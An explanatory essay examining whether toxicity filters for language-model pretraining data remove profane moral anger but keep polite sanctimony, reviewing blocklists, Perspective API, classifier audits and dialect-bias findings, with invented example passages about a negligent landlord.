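# Do toxicity filters remove blunt moral anger and keep polite sanctimony?

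## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually filter abusive, obscene or badly written pages out of the web text their models learn from. The claim is that these filters remove moral anger expressed with swearing but keep moral writing that is polite and self-congratulatory, and that models trained on the remaining text therefore lean towards a sanctimonious style.

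No published study appears to have tested the whole claim. It depends on several smaller claims about filters, the web and training, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Where the text comes from and what happens to it

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialist chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given the first half of a sermon or a rant, it will usually continue it in the same tone. A base model's "moral style" is therefore what it tends to write when the prompt leaves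 the tone open.

Developers filter web text before training language models on it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, removal of duplicates, then toxicity filtering. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen sample of good text, or that meets formal standards, and drops the rest. A toxicity filter is a rule or a classifier that removes abusive, obscene or hateful text. Developers filter for quality because junk text makes training less efficient, and for toxicity because a model trained on a lot of abusive text is more likely to produce it.

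Wang and colleagues use a definition of toxicity that is common in the field, under which a text is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Whether the speaker is right makes no difference, so a tenant with a just complaint can be toxic if she swears at her landlord. But it may also cover sanctimony, since people commonly leave discussions because they are being talked down to. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether filters treat blunt anger and sanctimony differently, which depends on how real filters behave.

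Outsiders can also only partly answer this question. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) describes toxicity and quality filters as "now a staple in pretraining", but many developers of prominent models don't document their filtering, or name the filters without giving their reasons or the effects. Most of what outsiders can check concerns public corpora and fairly small models.

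After pretraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on chosen examples of good answers and reward or penalize its outputs according to human feedback. This matters to the claim because any tilt the model picked up from the corpus must persist through post-training to affect the assistant. Post-training also directly shapes the model's manner, which pretraining shapes only as a by-product of predicting text.

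### Four ways to condemn a landlord

A moral register is the way someone voices a moral judgement, as distinct from what they are judging. The claim involves at least two registers, the angry one that filters supposedly remove and the polite one they supposedly keep. A fair test needs two more. Suppose a landlord has left his tenants without heat for eleven days in January. The following invented passages all condemn him.

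Profane moral anger is moral condemnation with swearing or crude insult in it:

> We've had no heat for eleven days, in January, with a baby on the third floor. The greedy bastard cashed our rent on the first and hasn't answered his fucking phone since. He is freezing a child to save a few hundred quid and he should be ashamed of himself.

Plain moral anger is openly angry too, but without the profanity:

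> We've had no heat for eleven days, in January, with a baby on the third floor. The man cashed our rent on the first and hasn't answered his phone since. He is freezing a child to save a few hundred quid and he should be ashamed of himself.

Civil sanctimony is moral writing in polite words that displays the writer's own virtue or talks down to others:

> As someone who has always put people before profit, I simply could not sleep knowing a family in my building was cold. It saddens me that some landlords are still so early in their moral journey. One can only hope that in time they will see what the rest of us understand about compassion.

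Plain moral argument is civil as well, but it gives reasons, and it does so without self-praise or condescension:

> The landlord should restore the heat today, or pay for his tenants to stay somewhere else until he can. They have paid rent for a home that is fit to live in, and a flat without heat in January is not. The baby on the third floor is at real risk, and the repair would be a far smaller burden on him than the delay is on them.

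The two angry passages differ by only three words, so if a filter removes one and keeps the other, the crude words are the reason. The plain argument helps distinguish a filter that favors sanctimony from one that favors polite prose in general. A filter that keeps sanctimony and plain argument at equal rates doesn't change the proportion between them. It makes the corpus more polite, which is a weaker effect than the critics have in mind.

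Real writing is messier than these examples. People swear and show off in the same sentence, and a good argument can include a sneer.

### Why sanctimony is hard to spot

Profanity is easy to find because it consists of specific words, but sanctimony is harder to find. The closest concept in philosophy is moral grandstanding, which *Moral Grandstanding* (Warmke and Tosi, 2016) introduced as the use of public discourse for moral self-promotion. *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* (Tosi and Warmke, 2021) gives a fuller account, in which a grandstander wants others to be impressed by her moral qualities and says something in public to satisfy that desire.

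Someone who weeps in public over injustice, or who dismisses an opponent as beneath contempt, is grandstanding only if she wants to impress others. Flowerree and Satta therefore argue in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* that nothing in the content or presentation of a remark marks it as grandstanding, and that listeners usually can't tell whether it is. Grandstanders make it harder to tell by being indirect, since nobody wins admiration by announcing "I am a morally excellent person".

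Tosi and Warmke are more hopeful about listeners, who may know the speaker's character and her history of moral talk, and can hear her tone of voice. Flowerree and Satta reply that people often misread that context, above all on social media and when the speaker belongs to the other political side. The dispute hardly matters for filters, which get only text, with no tone of voice and usually no history. A filter can also miss offence that a remark implies but doesn't state. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared human ratings of American television news with scores from Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The service could not detect sarcasm or snark, and it gave low scores to some snippets that people had found uncivil.

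Grandstanding is also not quite the same as civil sanctimony. Tosi and Warmke expect some grandstanding to take the form of excessive outrage, so some grandstanders swear, and a toxicity filter may well catch them. A writer can also be condescending out of habit, without trying to impress an audience.

This is a good reason to define civil sanctimony by the text rather than by the writer's motives. A reader could code three visible signs: the writer refers to her own virtue, talks down to the people she is addressing or describing, or condemns without giving a reason. The invented sanctimonious passage has all three. No single sign is conclusive. A writer who says "As a nurse who has treated hypothermia" is referring to herself, but to her expertise rather than her virtue. Condemnation without reasons is also common in plain anger, so it is probably the weakest sign.

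The closest evidence on whether readers can apply signs like these consistently comes from *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025). It contains 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and readers' letters, each with at least one word from a dictionary of moral vocabulary. Two people with a background in linguistics separately judged whether each passage was a "moralization", meaning an argument that invokes a moral value to back a demand. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is respectable for a category so hard to define.

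However, it is less solid than it looks, because the amount of moralizing found evidently depends on how carefully annotators look. Three experts later rechecked the test-set passages first labeled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. In the finished corpus, moralizations make up 45% of the test set but only 18% of the rest, a gap that Becker and colleagues attribute mainly to this second review. Moral vocabulary is also a poor guide, since most of the passages that contained it were not moralizing.

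Moralization in this sense is different from sanctimony. The plain argument about the heating would count as moralization because it bases a demand on fairness and the risk of harm, but it isn't sanctimonious. The German corpus supports the claim that trained readers can code moral language with fair agreement, but how well they would agree on condescension or self-praise remains open.

### The five premises

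Five things must hold for the claim to be true. The removal rate, meaning the share of a given kind of text that a filter removes, is a useful measure for the first two.

1. Toxicity filters remove much of the profane moral anger in raw web text. To check this, one would run filters that developers really use over a labelled set of such passages. A removal rate no higher than that for ordinary web pages would refute the premise. If plain moral anger disappeared at the same high rate, the premise would survive, but swearing would no longer be the explanation.

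2. The same filters remove little civil sanctimony. A removal rate close to the one for profane moral anger would refute this. The removal rate for plain moral argument belongs next to it, because it shows whether sanctimony gets any easier passage than other civil moral writing.

3. Both registers are common enough in raw web text for the difference to matter. A count could refute this. If profane moral anger makes up a tiny sliver of the web, a filter could remove every last example and leave the corpus much as it was. If civil sanctimony is very rare, there is little of it for a model to absorb, however freely it passes.

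4. A model's moral style follows the mix that remains. The direct test is to pretrain models that are alike in everything but the filter, put the same grievances to them, and have readers code the replies without knowing which model wrote which. If the model from the filtered corpus were no more sanctimonious than the other, the premise would fail. Experiments of roughly this shape exist. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on corpora that differed in one respect at a time, and the strength of the toxicity filter was one of those respects. But they measured toxic output, the ability to recognize toxic text and the ability to answer questions. They did not measure moralizing.

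5. The effect survives post-training. Here one would put the same models through identical post-training and compare them again. If the difference vanished, the claim might still be true of base models, but it would be false of the assistants that people actually use. There is some reason to expect pressure in that direction. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published a constitution, a document that sets out how it wants the model to behave. Among the faults it lists are lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance and being "unnecessarily preachy, sanctimonious, or paternalistic" in wording. That is a statement of intent and no measure of success, though it does mean that at least one major developer is trying to train the trait out.

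The first two premises are the easiest to test, and people are most likely to have seen examples of them, but they concern only filters. Even if filters removed nearly all profane moral anger and kept every sanctimonious page, the resulting models might be no preachier than any others. A base model might take its tone mostly from the prompt, or learn the angry register well enough from the examples the filter missed. It might also pick up a tilt toward sanctimony that a few weeks of post-training then remove.

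A preachy chatbot is also weak evidence for the claim, because post-training alone could produce one. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer cautious ones with a moral reminder attached, the model will learn to attach moral reminders, whatever its developers did to the corpus. Only a comparison that varies the pretraining filter and holds post-training fixed could separate the two explanations.

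## How does a toxicity filter decide what to remove?

Some toxicity filters are lists of forbidden words or web addresses. Others are classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a text a category or score. Whether a filter removes the tenant's complaint depends on how much text it handles at once, who labelled the examples, where the developers set the cutoff and what the score represents.

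### Word lists

The best-known blocklist is the one used for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from web pages. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), C4's makers removed the whole page if it contained even one word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". This method uses no labelled examples and doesn't calculate a score.

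Of the four passages about the landlord, only the profane one contains a word on this list ("fucking"), so the blocklist removes its page. It keeps the plain angry passage, the sanctimonious one and the plain argument, without distinguishing among them.

How much text a filter removes at once matters as much as which words it looks for. If the tenant posts her complaint under a newspaper's report on heating failures, C4's rule removes the report and every comment on the page, including any sanctimonious ones. ROOTS, another open corpus, used a gentler rule that removed texts with a high ratio of words associated with pornographic spam. A rule like that would not remove a long page for one "fucking".

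A blocklist also matches strings of letters regardless of meaning. Arnett and colleagues found the word "bitch" many times in one set of historical newspapers, and it always meant a female dog or other animal. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied the C4 blocklist to web sentences that name people, and the five most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Some of the matches for "dick" are presumably men named Dick. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a refined version of Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, and its top five matches included "slave" and even "married to".

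Some developers also filter by web address. Arnett and colleagues report that the developers of FineWeb, a large open corpus, and of Meta's Llama 3 excluded pages from blacklisted addresses. This can reduce pornography, but it doesn't directly address other offensive text. The method doesn't use a page's wording, so it would keep or remove all four passages together, depending on the site.

### Classifiers trained on people's labels

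A classifier can assess a whole sentence instead of looking for single words, but what it learns depends on its labels. The package profanity-check is a simple example. Its developer trained it on short texts that people had labelled clean or profane. It returns a probability that a new text is profane, and the user chooses the cutoff. Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8 in their tests. They report that the makers of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, used the package to remove toxic text. Profanity-check is designed to detect bad language, so it would be working as intended if it gave the profane landlord passage a high score.

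Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models, was filtered with classifiers built with fastText. This method is fast enough for enormous corpora because it averages over the words and word fragments in a text and largely ignores their order. The classifiers were trained on public online comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had released with labels. They use the labels "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the hate classifier to single sentences and counted a sentence as harmful if the classifier labeled it "hate".

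Annotators labeled profanity to train one tool and abuse to train the other. Neither tool was trained on labels for moral fault, and a justified complaint can contain both profanity and abuse.

### What a Perspective score measures

Jigsaw also built Perspective API, which it launched in 2017 and which became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. It scores a sentence or short text from 0 to 1. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed how the score is produced. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, with eight examples to guide them but without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label and trained neural networks to predict it. In the resulting models, certain words and combinations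 of words raise the score.

The score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a comment at 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one at 0.6. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that four in five readers would object. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real corpus. They conclude that the score doesn't correspond to how common or severe the toxicity is, or to how widely people agree on it.

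Wang and colleagues use Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity, which appears in nearly the same words in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Under this definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. But the crowd workers' instructions, as Rieder and Skop quote them, required only one of these conditions, covering a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

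That small change affects both halves of the claim about moral style. Rudeness alone is enough to make an angry comment count as toxic, even if everyone would have stayed to hear the tenant out, and a polite but sanctimonious comment could also count if it put people off. The change doesn't show whether the workers rated condescending comments as toxic in practice, though some later datasets label condescension explicitly.

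The workers also did not have to decide whether anyone deserved the rudeness. A worker who reads "the greedy bastard cashed our rent" cannot find out whether he did, and a polite lie about him can be less toxic, in this sense, than that sentence, even if the sentence is true. Rieder and Skop point out more generally that the term "toxicity" groups together trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage.

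Perspective has no fixed cutoff either. Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers chose one study by study, often without reporting it, and give 0.7 as an example. Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8, and another team, discussed below, used 0.4. Long texts can also cause problems, because the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. The tenant's complaint would fit within that limit, but if she had put it after two civil paragraphs about the boiler, it might not have affected the score unless the developer had first split the text into pieces.

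Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen critique the tool. Of the other 223, they classed 83 as comparing other systems with it, 50 as using it to measure online discourse, 61 as using it to evaluate language models and 29 as using it to filter training data. Filtering is the least common of the four uses, but it includes work at Google and DeepMind, and Cohere has reported a related pipeline. According to Arnett and colleagues, PaLM 2's developers at Google used Perspective to label toxicity in some of the training text with control markers, without deleting it.

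The survey gives good reasons to be careful with any result based on these scores:

- Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog and without letting users stay on an earlier version. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.
- On tweets by members of the US Congress, no cutoff brought the scores into good agreement with human coding of incivility. The best result was 0.33 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found.
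- An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Two developers who both "filtered with Perspective at 0.7" may have removed different text. The score also appears to be a poor measure of incivility in political speech, where much moral condemnation occurs.

Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers used the same tool, Perspective, to filter the training text and to grade the resulting model. If Perspective wrongly flags a kind of speech, the filter removes it, and the model then scores well for not producing it. A toxicity score is also a poor measure of moral style, because a model that had become more sanctimonious but no ruder could still earn an excellent one.

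Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and offers no direct help with migration. It stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026, so only people who already have access can test how Perspective scores profane anger and civil sanctimony before the shutdown. Researchers will still be able to study some of Perspective's behavior afterward, because Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

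The definition remains in use despite the closure, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on the comment datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### Filters trained on a language model's labels

Some newer filters replace the crowd workers with a language model, which makes it affordable to label whole pages under detailed instructions. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wanted to distinguish pages about a harm from pages that commit it. Their example is a medical article on suicide prevention, which a cruder filter may remove because it contains the term "self-harm".

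The HarmFormer classifier covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, it assigns a page to one of three classes. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harm, Topical pages discuss it neutrally, and Toxic pages promote or commit it. It doesn't give a toxicity score, so users can't set their own cutoff. It takes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a web page's text, which is several hundred words.

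GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, labelled the training data for HarmFormer. Two in-house experts labelled 491 pages, which Mendu and colleagues used to refine their instructions to GPT-4 Omni. They then used it to label three million pages and trained HarmFormer on a selection of about 250,000. On held-out pages, HarmFormer reached an F1 of 0.85 for toxic content overall, but only 0.51 for hate and violence and 0.61 for ideological harm. GPT-4 Omni also labelled those test pages, so the scores measure how well HarmFormer imitates GPT-4 Omni, not how often HarmFormer is right.

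The 491 expert-labelled pages are a better test, although they apply only to the GPT-4 Omni labels. Those labels reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.63 for Perspective at a cutoff of 0.4. Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages. But the comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, since the pages include harms it wasn't trained to detect, such as drug dealing and health misinformation.

None of the four passages about the landlord is toxic on a plain reading of the five definitions. The tenant is swearing at one man about a boiler, while the definitions cover harms such as promoting hatred of a group or selling drugs. I expect a filter built on these definitions to keep much of the profane anger that a blocklist removes. But Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic ideological harm include a Reddit thread whose address cuts off after "why are conservatives so fucking". It's unclear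 whether the thread was labelled toxic because of the swearing, the contempt for a political group or something further down.

The GPT-4 Omni labels also give a rough check on what C4's blocklist achieved. Mendu and colleagues found toxic sexual content on 2.2% of pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build C4 and many other corpora, but on only 0.5% of C4 pages. For hate and violence, the figures were 0.2% for Common Crawl and 0.3% for C4. C4 also went through other filters, so these differences can't be attributed to the blocklist alone, but they are about what one would expect from a list that mostly catches pornography.

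Celadon, Arnett and colleagues' classifier, departs further from the idea of toxicity as rudeness. They work for Pleias, a French company that trains models on public-domain text, much of it from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and newspapers. A classifier made for the modern web did badly on this material. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words like "fear" and "army".

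Celadon scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, plus violence and abuse. A 0 means the text mentions these subjects objectively or not at all, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Arnett and colleagues labelled only 15 passages by hand, as a standard for choosing and instructing a language model. They chose Llama 3.1, used it to label two million passages, and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. The human annotators disregarded slurs and offensive words because the aim was to detect bias rather than vocabulary.

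The filter adds up the five scores. A total of 7 or more counts as toxic, while a total from 4 to 6, or a 3 on any single dimension, counts as mildly toxic. Since each dimension can contribute at most 3, a text has to score on at least three of them to reach 7. The tenant's complaint might score for violence ("freezing a child"), since Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violent events, but that alone couldn't make it toxic. Arnett and colleagues have a language model add a content warning to mildly toxic texts and rewrite toxic ones, instead of deleting either.

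The premise that toxicity filters remove swearing is true by construction for C4's blocklist, but it looks much weaker for a design like Celadon's. However, fifteen hand-labelled passages are limited evidence, and Celadon is a filter for old books.

### What developers report, and how much the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out which of these filters developers use. They distinguish eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus: word lists, address lists, toxicity classifiers, quality filters, taking text only from authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, collecting pages by some sign of approval (for example, links that Reddit users upvoted), involving human evaluators, and following an internal safety policy. Their results table lists four models or model families under toxicity classifiers: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo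 and Yi-Lightning. It lists ten as not mentioning any such filtering, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

Developers' disclosure of how they filter harmful content rose and then fell. The developers of early models such as BERT trained them without considering harmful content. A second group, which Stranisci and Hardmeier connect with a wave of criticism around 2021, described their filters and often released them. More recent reports tend to be generic, though Dolma's is one of the exceptions. Gemma's, for instance, gives little detail beyond "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". The newest reports in the survey's table are from 2024, so it doesn't cover the corpora of 2025 and 2026.

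Stranisci and Hardmeier name DeepMind's Gopher as a model whose training involved Perspective, but Arnett and colleagues write that its makers filtered the data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly removes pornography. These accounts could both be true, since developers also use Perspective for evaluation. As filters, though, the two tools would treat an angry tenant's complaint very differently.

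Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters over the same text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl release, and picked out mentions of real people they could link to a database entry. That left about 128,000 mentions per sample, which they divided into four groups by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table gives the lowest and highest share of mentions that each filter removed across the four groups.

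| Filter | Share of mentions removed |
|---|---|
| C4 word list | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.8 | 0.11–0.13% |
| fastText (as for Dolma) | 0.3–0.9% |
| profanity-check, cutoff 0.8 | 0.21–0.89% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 11.2–17.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 33.1–44.6% |

The C4 list removed far more text than any of the toxicity classifiers, and Perspective removed almost nothing. But Stranisci and Hardmeier chose the 0.8 cutoff, in line with earlier research, and a cutoff of 0.4 would remove more text. They also applied the word lists to sentences, while the makers of C4 removed whole pages. If one sentence in fifty contained a listed word, and these sentences were scattered at random, about 64% of fifty-sentence pages would contain at least one. Real matches cluster, especially on pornographic pages, so the true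 loss is smaller, but removing whole pages still discards much more text than the sentence figures suggest.

All the word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women most, and the most common occupation among the Western women they filtered out was pornographic actor, which reflects the lists' sexual slant. These results don't measure how often filters remove moral anger, because the sample consists of sentences that name people, on any subject.

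The classifiers only partly agree on which sentences to flag. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and fastText flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged, so nearly two thirds of what a Dolma-style fastText filter removes would survive a filter based on profanity-check. A removal rate for profane anger measured with one filter therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

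Quality filters mostly fail to remove the sentences that other filters flag as harmful, and the two described here kept those sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the share of harmful sentences it kept as 93.5% in their text and 90.5% in their table. The filter modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones.

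### Does the definition favor civil speech?

Some critics think toxicity filters have a more basic problem than their thresholds and labels. They say toxicity detection rests on a language ideology, a term from linguistic anthropology for a set of beliefs about language, including what good speech is like. In *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification*, Castelle (2018) examined abusive-language classifiers from this perspective, using comments from Wikipedia, Facebook and the programming site Stack Overflow. He argued that designers of these classifiers need theories of pragmatics, the study of what people do with words in a situation.

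Chronis (2026) goes further in *NLP as language ideology*, arguing that the industry constructs "toxic" language by contrasting civil, healthy and rational speech with toxic, emotional speech. In this scheme, the ideal speaker states facts and debates them calmly. She illustrates this with a dataset for "detoxifying" text, where the aim is to rewrite a toxic sentence without changing its factual content. The rewrite loses everything else the sentence did, such as expressing a feeling or showing where the speaker stands socially. Rewriting the tenant's complaint this way would keep the eleven days, the rent and the unanswered phone but remove her fury, which was a good part of what she had to tell us.

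Chronis adds that the category may reinforce exclusionary norms of white maleness, and that it encourages online behavior that is profitable for platforms. Rieder and Skop argue that civility can protect marginalized people by securing them a fair share of respect, but that it can also serve an elite that wants the "rightfully angry" to accept their situation quietly.

I find the charge fairly convincing for Perspective, whose raters had instructions about rudeness but none about justice. It fits a blocklist less well. The plain angry passage is as emotional as the profane one, but it gets through C4's list because it contains none of the listed words.

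The charge also doesn't fully explain why sanctimony would survive. In Chronis's terms, a filter that favored factual, reasoned speech above everything else should rate the plain argument highest and the sanctimonious passage about the landlord poorly, because that passage contains almost no information about the heating and a great deal about the speaker. If sanctimony passes easily, the likelier reason is that it contains no rude words. A preference for civil speech therefore explains at most why sanctimony and plain argument both survive.

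Defenders of these filters can reply that they were designed to reduce real abuse quickly, not to rank moral styles. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw said it worried that harassment drives people out of conversations entirely, and cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone harassed. Speed also matters because a pretraining corpus can run to trillions of words. Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages with Llama 3.1 and five minutes with Celadon. A filter that weighed whether each outburst was justified would be slower still, and it may not be possible to build one.

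This is a good answer to the accusation that someone set out to favor the polite, but a weaker one to the claim about moral style, which concerns what the filters do, whatever anyone intended. It also defends Jigsaw better than it defends the developers who filter training data with Jigsaw's scores, because Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation on the ground that machine learning models will always make some mistakes. A newspaper that follows this advice has a moderator who can read the tenant's comment and let it through, but when a developer filters billions of pages before training, no one reviews the filter's decisions.

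## Do toxicity filters throw out angry moral speech that swears?

C4's word list is designed to remove text that contains even one listed word, so it throws out the tenant's complaint. It is harder to say what classifiers do, because no published study appears to have collected profane moral condemnations, run pretraining filters over them and counted how many they kept. Any answer about classifiers has to rest on related research into swearing in general, dialect, sexual content and the people who supply the labels.

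### Why one swearword can outweigh the rest of a comment

A classifier learns which features of a text predict the labels people gave it. Suppose that 1,000 comments in its training data contain the word "fucking" and that raters called 850 of them toxic (the numbers are invented). The classifier can label those 850 correctly just by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. To label the other 150 correctly, it would have to learn how swearing at a stranger differs from swearing about a stubbed toe, and it has few examples to learn from.

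Swearing and perceived abuse occur together in real comments. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and anyone who found it at least slightly toxic also marked the reasons. Profanity was among the reasons for 59% of the slightly toxic comments and 78% of the extremely toxic ones.

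Kumar and colleagues asked 79 people in a pilot survey how they decide whether a comment is toxic. Only 19% mentioned profanity or obscenity, while about 60% mentioned insults, so most people apparently don't equate toxicity with swearing. But a classifier learns only from the comments and their labels, and most of the comments labelled toxic also contain profanity. The link between profanity and toxic labels may be weaker in ordinary comments, since Kumar and colleagues chose theirs partly by Perspective score.

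In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) warned that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords, slurs and other "bad" words. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, with equal numbers from four bands of Perspective toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. In the appendix, they report a correlation of 0.43 between the toxicity scores of the first halves and the amount of profanity in them. The correlation was only 0.10 for the words "woman", "gay" and "black", and 0.04 for "man", "straight" and "white".

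Squaring 0.43 gives about 0.18, so a count of swearwords accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in these scores. Profanity is an important cue, but far from the only one. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since 2020, so the figure may have changed. Gehman and colleagues counted swearwords mainly to find out whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked them up from its prompts. It did, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.17.

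None of this separates moral anger from other swearing. Two documents from GPT-2's training data, which Gehman and colleagues print as examples of toxic text, come closer. In one, the writer accuses the left of tolerating misogyny when the target is a conservative woman, apparently quoting the words "dumb bitch" to condemn them. It scored 0.84. In the other, from a banned Reddit forum called WhiteRights, the writer rages at "lying" journalists and calls for people to shame them in public. That document scored 0.61, and the printed excerpt contains no swearing.

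A developer who filtered at 0.7 or 0.8 would remove the complaint about misogyny and keep the white nationalist's tirade. Two documents can't establish a pattern, and only excerpts of them are printed. But they illustrate what can happen when a filter gives more weight to a crude word than to the point someone is using it to make.

### What C4's word list removed

The best evidence on a real blocklist comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which compares C4 with a version built the same way but without the word list. The list removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion).

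The removed documents were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, at roughly 1,400 tokens each against 430. This is expected, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list's compilers wanted to keep crude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where blocking a harmless suggestion does almost no damage. When the list was used to filter documents, each false alarm removed a whole page.

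Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters were largely sexual and held 31% of the documents. Other clusters concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. So most of the removed documents weren't mainly sexual, but they weren't necessarily angry either, since a page about contraception can contain a listed word without condemning anyone.

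Because "sex" is on the list, a page can be removed for its subject alone. Dodge and colleagues found that mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of the removed documents discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. A furious essay about sexual abuse in a church or a sermon against sex before marriage could be removed in the same way, even if neither contained swearing. Moral writing would then be lost because of its subject, not because of a bias against swearing.

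The differences by dialect are larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and census data, to assign each document its likeliest variety of English. They then calculated how much of each variety the word list had removed:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
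| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of C4's documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English, which had made up only about 0.1% before the list was applied.

Part of the gap in removal rates could be circular. If the model learned from the tweets to associate certain swearwords with African American English, it would tend to label pages containing those words as that dialect, and the blocklist would remove them. The list also contains a reclaimed slur. Dodge and colleagues note that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

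### What readers would have kept

Stranisci and Hardmeier followed up their comparison of seven filters with *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails. A guardrail is a model that checks prompts or answers while a chatbot is in use, so it doesn't affect the pretraining corpus. The filters were C4's word list, the refined Hatebase list, Dolma's fastText classifier, and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and a research model called MD-Judge.

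The team ran all seven filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin, taken from about 103,000 English documents. At least one filter flagged each of 72,659 sentences. C4's list agreed moderately with two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (a kappa of about 0.50 with each), and less with Llama Guard (0.25). The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only about 0.3 with each of them.

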